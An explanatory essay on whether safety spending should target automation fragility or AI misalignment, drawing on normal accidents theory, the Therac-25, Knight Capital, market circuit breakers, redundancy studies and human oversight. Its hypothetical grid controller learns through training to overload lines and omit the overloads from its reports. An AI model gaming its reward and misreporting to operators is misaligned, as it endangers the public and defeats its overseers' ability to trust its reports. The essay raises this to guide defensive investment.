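# How the source of catastrophic risk changes which safety investments make sense

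## What are the two sources of risk, and why would they call for different spending?

Automated systems run power grids, refineries, stock exchanges and aircraft, and they increasingly contain artificial intelligence (AI). Such a system can cause a catastrophe by breaking down. A part fails, somebody misreads a display, or two subsystems affect each other in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before people can stop it. A system with a capable enough AI can also cause a catastrophe while working well, because it is pursuing a goal its developers did not want. Both can lead to the same blackout or explosion, but preventing them takes different measures, so a government, company or charity should fund different safety work depending on which risk it wants to reduce.

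Automation fragility is the tendency of complex, tightly connected automated systems to fail through faults, errors and unforeseen interactions, whether or not they contain AI. AI-specific risk arises because an AI system is capable, has learned its behaviour instead of being programmed with it, and may pursue goals its developers or users did not intend. The gap between its goals and the intended ones is called misalignment.

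The usual measures against fragility come from ordinary safety engineering. An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible unless stated conditions hold; for example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. A circuit breaker halts a process automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. (Machine-learning researchers use the same name for a different thing, a training technique.) Redundancy means having several components that can do the same job, so that one can fail without the system failing. Human approval means that an action takes effect only after a person agrees to it. These safeguards are all generic, in that an engineer can install them whether or not the system contains AI.

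The AI-specific measures come from a younger field. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a trained model that produce its behaviour. Capability evaluations test what a system can do, rather than what it tends to do, so that developers learn before release whether it could, for example, break into a computer network.

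The essay *alignment is not all you need* gives a common view of which remedy suits which problem. It recommends cautious deployment for AI systems that make mistakes, arguing that such mistakes are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe outside specific contexts. It describes a much worse outlook for misalignment, where the remedy may require quickly solving fundamental problems in machine learning, decision theory and philosophy. Someone who accepts that ranking and cares mainly about the very worst outcomes has little reason to pay for interlocks.

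How far to accept this depends partly on how likely the AI-specific catastrophe is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into premises, beginning with the claim that the relevant systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070, and assigns a rough subjective credence to each. It arrives at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. A May 2022 update raised the estimate to more than 10%. The estimate is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in about a year on one person's reflection, and a budget that relies on it should allow for that.

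### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow made the case for worrying about fragility in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI systems. Perrow's two conditions are complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways the operators did not plan for and cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when there is so little slack that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone understands it. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled, but its interactions are easy to predict. A large university has complex interactions, but a cancelled lecture does little damage because everything else can wait. A nuclear power station meets both conditions and can cause great harm when it fails.

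On Perrow's account, a system like that will eventually have a serious accident. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, and no particular blunder is needed to explain them. Operators cannot make sense of a normal accident while it is happening, whereas in the more common kind, one component fails and everyone understands what happened. At Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and Williams and Yampolskiy note that the second gauge added to the confusion.

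Reorganising does not offer an easy way out. Decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling and increases the complexity; centralising it does the reverse.

A rival school, high reliability theory, studies organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident and looks for what they have in common: redundancy, constant training, a culture of vigilance, and local decisions within firmly shared goals. Williams and Yampolskiy recount an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools by taking time into account. An accident may be certain in the long run but still lie beyond the working life of the plant, in which case "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". Good safety records also lead to complacency. Staff drift away from written procedure because the shortcuts work, and coordination loosens without anyone deciding that it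 should. Staff are then unprepared when an emergency suddenly demands tight coordination again.

Perrow's theory identifies the systems in which to expect trouble but doesn't give a rate. This is a real limitation for somebody dividing a budget, who needs a rate to compare fragility with a 5% or 10% chance of something worse.

### One grid, two controllers

An invented example helps distinguish the two sources. A regional power company lets an automated controller run its grid. Every few seconds the controller reads the load on each transmission line, decides which generators should run, and sends the company a report listing any line above its safe limit.

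In version one, a sensor on a busy line sticks and shows a load well below the true one. The controller calculates that the line has spare capacity and sends more power through it. The line overheats and drops out. Within seconds its load moves to neighbouring lines, some of those drop out too, and a city loses power. The engineers in the control room see the same false reading as the controller, so they get no warning. The stuck sensor is an ordinary component failure, and it causes a blackout only because the grid is tightly coupled.

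In version two, every sensor works. The developers trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator. Its score rose as running costs fell, and dropped for each overload it reported. Overloading a line saves money because the cheapest generators can then run at full capacity. The controller scored best in runs where it overloaded lines and left the overloads out of its reports. Training strengthened whatever had produced those runs, though nobody had instructed the controller to hide anything. For months, the reports show a healthy grid with low costs. Then, on a hot afternoon, the same line fails and the same city loses power.

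The second source of risk requires no malice and not even much intelligence. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that in reinforcement learning (training by reward), a system that gets an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its environment is doing what its designers specified, without understanding that it is breaking rules. The designers wanted a useful agent, but the training produced one that maximises reward.

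The two versions call for largely different spending. In version one, the company should put a second sensor on every busy line. In version two, a second sensor would only give the controller another true reading to leave out. The money would be better spent on the scoring rule, on testing whether the controller can doctor its reports, or on a way to inspect what it computes before it writes them, though none of these would fix a stuck sensor. The pattern of failure also differs. The stuck sensor could have been on any line, which makes it a chance failure, but the overloads are missing from the very place where the company looks for them, which makes that failure strategic.

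All this assumes the company knows which controller it has. If it does not, it has to decide how to divide its money between the two lists. A funder considering AI as a whole is in the same position.

### The replacement test

One way to tell the sources apart is to ask whether the same catastrophe would happen if ordinary software, or people following fixed rules, did the AI's job. If so, the cause is automation fragility, however much AI the system contained.

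"Ordinary software" has to mean a program whose behaviour somebody wrote down. Otherwise the test is meaningless, because a trained network is also software, and one could in principle write out its every response as a list of instructions. Replacing the AI with ordinary software removes the learned behaviour but keeps the speed and ease of copying. Replacing it with people who follow a rule book removes the speed too. A disaster that would still happen with ordinary software, but not with people, is a problem of fast automation rather than AI.

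The first version of the grid passes easily, because a hand-written program would also trust the stuck sensor, and so would dispatchers whose manual tells them to load each line up to its limit as shown on the dial. The dispatchers would be slower, and one of them might wonder why the reading never moved.

Version two fails the test, with a qualification. A program written to report every reading above the limit would do so, and so would dispatchers who stick to that rule. But dispatchers with some discretion and a bonus for low costs might well hide overloads, since people have always gamed the measures their employers set them. The only part of version two that is specific to AI is therefore that the deception came out of training, in a machine that everybody took to be following a rule. In some respects, this resembles fraud by an insider more than a machine fault.

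Learning alone does not make a failure AI-specific either. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. Some worked steadily for a long time, burst into oscillation, and then settled down again. During the steady periods, the incoming signal varied too little for the controller to estimate its coefficients, so they drifted. The oscillation then made the signal varied enough to correct the drift. The controller had no goal of its own, and its designers had written the adjustment rule themselves, but the system's complexity still produced a failure that nobody could foresee.

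Many problems that people discuss as AI problems pass the test, because many human services are already effectively automated. A supermarket cashier could do all sorts of things with a customer's shopping but in practice scans it, because the job comes with instructions and departing from them has bad consequences for the cashier. How closely such a service resembles a machine depends on what is at stake, how bad the consequences are for an individual who deviates, and how many people would have to deviate together to change the outcome. A clerk who sees that a rule is about to produce an absurd result will often apply it anyway if ignoring it would get them into trouble.

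Bias in court decisions is a problem of this sort, because we can ask whether sentences depend on the defendant's race without knowing whether a judge or an algorithm passed them. We can also ask how efficient a taxi service is without knowing whether its cars have drivers. Some remedies carry over too. For example, a screen between the musician and the jury at an orchestral audition would work on an artificial jury as well as on a human one. Other remedies work only for software or only for people. Engineers can restore yesterday's version of a faulty program, but nobody can do that with a clerk. A clerk can notice that a situation is new and refuse to go on, and a company that automates the job loses this safeguard, usually without accounting for the loss.

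The test gives clear answers in extreme cases, but its answers in other cases are arguable. We can know that people are working to rule without knowing where they will stop, and it is hard to predict how an institution will behave under strain even when its rules are public.

### Objections to the division

The best-known complaint about divisions of this sort is aimed at a related one, between AI accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that the word "accident" excuses developers, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he writes in the discussion under the post. He also thinks the word leads people to think that developers merely need to take more care, when the incentives are pushing all of them to take less.

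Several readers disagreed about the word "accident." John Wentworth replied that industrial accidents typically come from painfully obvious risks that no one mitigated, and Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes conceded that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, neither category fits. He defended a different distinction, between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Krueger doubted that this distinction is solid either, because intentions are incomplete specifications.

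Krueger's critics seem to be right about the word. His last point is harder to dismiss, because the definition of misalignment depends on what developers intend. The grid company wanted low costs and presumably wanted honest reports, but its score properly accounted only for costs. If its engineers knew about the loophole and shipped the controller anyway, it is not obvious what they intended. That blurs the boundary of AI-specific risk but does not change which safeguards would have caught the missing overloads.

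The accident category has a more practical defect for anyone deciding how to divide money. It includes both versions of the grid example, because neither company wanted a blackout. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) classifies an AI's competent pursuit of undesirable goals as an accident, provided no human intended the harm. That is reasonable for sorting harms by human intent, but it groups the stuck sensor with the doctored report, even though they need different remedies.

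Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add a third category, structural risk. They argue that accident and misuse both direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user, when the level of risk would often hardly change if that person behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. On one prominent reading of the First World War, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue about this, but if it is right, the railways did great harm while running as their builders intended.

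Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash involved neither a stuck sensor nor a hidden goal. Adding a second emergency brake would not have removed the pressure on the engineers, who could have switched that one off too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that technical investment is not enough by itself, and that regulation and legal liability have to change the pressures.

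Bales departs further from the two-source picture. In his model, AI causes several separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and ordinary malfunctions in critical infrastructure. These harms worsen one another, mainly by reducing society's ability to respond, much as Covid left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Together they could amount to an existential catastrophe, for instance through an extreme and lasting concentration of power, even though Bales assumes that nobody builds an AI with insatiable goals. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to explore, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, so his model yields no probability to compare with the others.

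Spending on the two sources of risk, misalignment and fragility, is hard to account for separately. Bales argues that an AI takeover would be easier in a society already weakened by lesser harms. If so, spending to reduce fragility also provides some protection against misalignment. He also points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still increase the total harm if connected systems depend on it and all fail together, which is an example of Perrow's tight coupling.

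Given these objections, the two sources are not a complete list of what might go wrong with AI. Deliberate misuse falls outside them, and competitive pressure affects both by determining whether anyone keeps the safeguards on. The division still works for a narrower question that buyers of safeguards have to answer, which is whether a measure that was installed and running would have stopped a particular failure. The answers differ for the stuck sensor and the doctored report, whoever was to blame and whatever pressures they were under.

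A real system can have both sources of risk. A controller that behaves like version two may also have a stuck sensor on its grid, and its reports will omit the strain on neighbouring lines that might have alerted engineers to the fault.

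## How well do interlocks, circuit breakers and redundancy contain ordinary failures?

The power company with the stuck sensor could protect itself in several standard ways. It could put an interlock on each line, which would prevent the controller from adding load unless a separate thermometer on the cable reads below a set temperature. It could install a circuit breaker in the original sense, a relay that disconnects the line when the current passes a limit. Or it could add redundancy with a second sensor. Engineers have long used all three, and the record from medicine, finance and software gives a fair idea of how well they work.

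### Interlocks and the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine sold by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

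The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a filter then spread the X-rays evenly. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on while the turntable was in the wrong place, with nothing to spread or weaken it. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off if something was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for most of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware.

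An ordinary single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The six patients received far more, though Leveson and Turner caution that nobody can know the exact doses.

| Clinic and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
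| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure, but less than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons later repaired |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

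At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up to correct it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it stop detecting corrections early in that period. If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings. The program apparently did not compare the two. Only a fast typist could trigger the fault, and the hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it.

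The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program contained a check on the turntable's position, in effect an interlock written in software. During set-up, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the three earliest accidents.

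The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same editing bug that killed the two patients at Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation centre, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to certain editing sequences and then to the bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so no patient was in danger.

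Comparisons this clean are rare in accident history. This one concerns only one bug, and nobody counted how many injuries the circuits prevented. Still, the interlocks worked against a fault that their designers did not know existed, in a machine whose users thought they only had a problem with fuses.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL did not install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses happened after that recommendation.

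That device might not have saved the Tyler patients, however, because their turntable was in the position the operator had asked for and the beam settings were wrong. An interlock protects against the specific condition it is wired to detect. AECL's eventual repairs included a turntable interlock and a hardware circuit that cut the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner note that the circuit protects against a wide range of hardware and software faults, because it responds to the radiation itself. If a buyer can afford only one interlock, a device that responds to the harm is usually a better purchase than one that responds to a suspected cause.

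### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Unlike an interlock, a circuit breaker acts only once something has already gone wrong, so its value depends on how soon it trips.

Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, lacked a circuit breaker where it needed one. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router was handling 212 small orders from retail customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reports in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. It kept buying and selling because a known coding defect had left it unable to detect when it had filled an order, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

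When Knight stopped the erroneous trading, it had an unwanted net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The SEC put the loss at over $460 million. The loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had firm-wide capital limits and a tool for monitoring risk. But the tool was not linked to the system that entered orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop trading, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a legal case summary. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, the SEC found, and nobody acted on them that day. If the losses built up evenly,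 an automatic halt after two minutes would have held them to about $20 million. Connecting the existing limits to the order system would presumably have cost far less than the losses such a halt would have prevented.

A circuit breaker for a whole market is harder to judge. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. A single firm had set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion, in a market already nervous about news from Europe. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator (the CFTC), wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that traders who profit from price differences between markets then carried the shock from one venue to the next, and that disruption was widespread within minutes.

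The firm's selling program entered orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Such a rule keeps a large seller inconspicuous in a calm market, but volume soars in a panic because everybody is trying to sell the same contracts, so the program sold faster as conditions got worse.

An automatic breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange seems to have ended the fall by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover, and the staffs of the two regulators gave the pause some credit in their joint findings that September. The older market-wide breaker did not trip, because the Dow had not fallen far enough. Individual shares had no comparable protection, and some briefly traded for a penny.

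Regulators and exchanges added halts for individual stocks in June 2010. In 2013 they began replacing these with Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a moving band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large stocks the band is normally 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators and exchanges also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. Trading in all stocks now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, though neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

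On 24 August 2015, share prices dropped sharply at the opening, but not by the 7% that would have stopped all trading. The new halts on individual securities were triggered 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that itself trades like a share, and dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. With many of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, dealers could not value the baskets. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, stopped, reopened and stopped again. Each halt worked as designed, but together they made the remaining prices harder to trust. Electrical breakers can also spread problems through a grid, because disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its load to neighbouring lines. The exchanges later changed the procedure for reopening a halted security.

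In March 2020, as Covid spread, the 7% breaker tripped on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. No fall reached 13%. On the 16th trading halted seconds after the opening, and the index still ended the day about 12% down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. That is mildly encouraging, but the group included the people who run the halts, and four days in one month are a small sample. Investors also had good reason to sell on those days, and a pause can't do much about bad news, though it can help correct a mistaken price.

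Economists worry that a circuit breaker can help cause the trading halt itself, which they call the magnet effect. Someone who fears that trading is about to stop has a reason to sell immediately, and if enough people do so, they trigger the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, that a breaker can thus make prices more likely to reach the limit. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Field evidence is mixed. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one.

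In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Both limits tripped on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. The narrow gap between the limits may have been the main fault, because anyone still holding shares after the pause had reason to sell before a further small drop closed the market.

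Trading halts happen on unusually bad days, and researchers can't observe the same day without the halt, so nobody has a clean estimate of how much halts help. The Knight case and the five-second pause suggest that breakers are good value against a runaway program or a momentary shortage of buyers. The magnet effect is a problem only where the people or programs being halted can anticipate the limit, so it doesn't apply to a relay that protects a power line from overheating.

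### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundancy is appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose a sensor fails to report an overload one time in 100. With two sensors, either of which can raise the alarm, the overload is missed only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A third sensor would make it one in a million.

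If two sensors each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. But the sensors may have come from the same factory, and the same technician may have miscalibrated both. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a common cause that disables both. That cause then occurs with probability 0.001. Each sensor also fails on its own with a probability of about 0.009, and the chance that both do so is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent sensors.

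| Number of sensors | All failures independent | 5% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 | 0.00100 |

With a common-cause share of 10%, the second sensor is well worth buying, but a third adds almost nothing, lowering the probability of failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. The company would do much better to keep two sensors and halve the common-cause share, perhaps by buying the second from a different manufacturer that uses a different method of measurement. Data sheets don't list the common-cause share, so the company has to estimate it from experience with similar equipment, and an error in that estimate makes the whole calculation wrong.

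### Can separately written programs back each other up?

Physical parts often wear out at different times, so it can be reasonable to assume that they fail independently. The same conclusion "is not immediate for software", according to the abstract of a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a system with three of them uses any answer that two agree on. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

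John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in an experiment published in 1986. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-launch decision. They all worked from the same six-page specification, which didn't say how to solve the problem, so that they had as much freedom as possible. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs drawn to resemble realistic use.

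In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested independently written versions of the same program. The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. But several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

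Using three versions of a program and taking a majority vote still improved reliability, at roughly three times the cost of a single version. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three versions failed with an average probability of 0.00004, against 0.0007 for a single version, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 450 times, because a group fails only when at least two of its three versions fail together, which would have happened with a probability of about 0.0000015.

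Some of the programs that failed on the same inputs had faults in seemingly unrelated places. This puzzled the experimenters until they looked at what each program was computing for those inputs. Certain inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different people got them wrong in different ways. The shared failures always involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. A program by one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those in a program by a student who had none.

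Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process on a small problem, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that none of their critics' published experiments had tested for independence. They also pointed out that the critics' more disciplined approach used a 64-page specification that fixed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

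Their strongest reply was the NASA-led study, which covered 20 programs from four universities and used a method close to the critics' own. It also found that failures were not independent, but its figures are more favorable to redundancy. The average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one version to 0.0002 for three, which is only about twice what independence would predict. Correlated failures evidently reduce the benefit of redundancy much more in some projects than in others, so the 1986 result should not be applied to every project.

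For systems that must almost never fail, even a small chance of redundant parts failing together matters. In American aviation rules, "extremely improbable" means no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so one system cannot be tested directly for that long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant parts fail independently at that level of reliability either.

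The other main obstacle was the cost of writing each program several times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that programmers have begun to experiment with many versions again now that AI language models can produce code cheaply. Lower prices make a third or a tenth version affordable, but they don't make the inputs that several programmers find difficult any easier to handle.

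### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studies nuclear weapons, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can reduce safety for several reasons. An added component may introduce a new common cause of failure. People who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully. And an organisation that feels better protected may run the system harder, which uses up the margin the backup was supposed to provide.

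The 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit illustrates the first of these. A piece of metal that the builders had added as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In the sensor example, a third sensor lowered the probability of failure by about 0.00008. If installing it creates even a 0.0001 chance of a new fault that causes the same blackout, the company is worse off than with two sensors.

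The Therac-25 accidents involved something like the false confidence that Sagan describes. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, modified the machine to tolerate a faulty one, and told hospitals that the change had made it safer by at least five orders of magnitude. A few months later, a patient at Yakima developed strange striped burns. The staff considered whether the wiring of her heating pad had caused them. Their physicist later explained that they did not believe she had received an overdose because the manufacturer had installed additional safety devices.

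Sagan shows that redundancy can backfire but does not establish how often it does. The Therac-20 circuits and the voting programs both gave a clear net benefit. His argument is still a good reason to count the faults that a new safeguard might introduce, and to be wary of adding a third or fourth layer, where the benefit is small enough for a side effect to cancel it.

### What these safeguards assume

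An engineer who installs any of these measures has to know which states are dangerous, such as a radiation beam that is on when the turntable is out of place, or a 7% fall in the market. Redundancy also depends on this knowledge, because a backup can only do the job described in its specification. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought to include, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. If three teams work from a specification with the same gap, their programs will probably all fail in that situation, and a vote among them won't catch the error.

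A safeguard also has to be able to measure something that reveals the dangerous state. In the March accident at Tyler, the display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 prescribed units of radiation, when he had received a massive overdose. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, and they gave a low reading. The operator reasonably concluded that the treatment had barely begun and pressed the key to continue. An automatic limit on the displayed dose would have failed for the same reason.

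Finally, a safeguard must have time to act before serious harm occurs. The Therac-25's original automatic cut-off waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a lethal dose. The redesigned circuit acted after a single pulse. At Knight Capital, the harm built up over 45 minutes, which would have been ample time for an automatic limit to act but was too short for staff trying to find the fault by hand.

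## When does a human in the loop prevent a disaster?

Interlocks, circuit breakers and spare sensors guard only against dangers that somebody anticipated. A person might notice a danger that nobody anticipated, which is the main argument for requiring human approval, often called keeping a human in the loop. Such a rule is easy to write, which may be why so many policies contain it. Whether it prevents a disaster depends on the approver's situation.

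### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that received the signal. His job was to pass warnings to commanders, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

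Petrov stood between an automatic system and a decision that nobody could have reversed, although he was not strictly approving an action. He had a few minutes to think. Ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, showed nothing, and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was an engineer who knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, so he was competent to judge its output. He also had the authority to report a false alarm and an obvious reason to care about getting it right.

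Any approver needs time, independent information, competence, authority and a reason to care. Petrov's case shows that a person who has them can stop a disaster, but one case can't show how often that happens. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had been far from certain. Nobody knows what his commanders would have done with a different report. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm, which probably discouraged later duty officers from using their judgement.

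### Ironies of automation

In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", which explains why approvers and supervisors so often lack these conditions. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system in case it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gradually forgets how to. Better automation gives the operator less practice, so she is less prepared to take over when it fails.

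Psychologists have since studied a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a dispatcher ignores an overheating power line because no warning light came on. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, as when the dispatcher adds load to the line because the software recommends it, even though a repair crew has just reported that the cable is sagging. Experts make both kinds of error. Green (2021) reviews this research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and notes that automation may change the kinds of mistakes people make without reducing the total.

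An alert, skilled approver can still lack the information needed to prevent a disaster. The Therac-25 operator at Tyler saw a falsely low dose on her display, so more training would not have helped her.

### Oversight in law

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

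An agency can easily get round restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign each one. Discretion gives officials real authority, but Green finds that they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges depart from scores that predict reoffending, they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same score. Officials therefore need the authority to refuse, but that authority does little by itself.

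Green also objects that oversight rules make faulty algorithms acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it knows to be unreliable on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification for public review and approval.

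One exception in his review is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened calls about child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors. They could also use the call itself and the family's records, which may explain why they did better. Most of the other evidence concerns predictions about people, where the right answer may not emerge for years. An engineer who approves a change to a power grid usually learns quickly whether it was a mistake, so the findings may somewhat understate how well human oversight works for physical systems.

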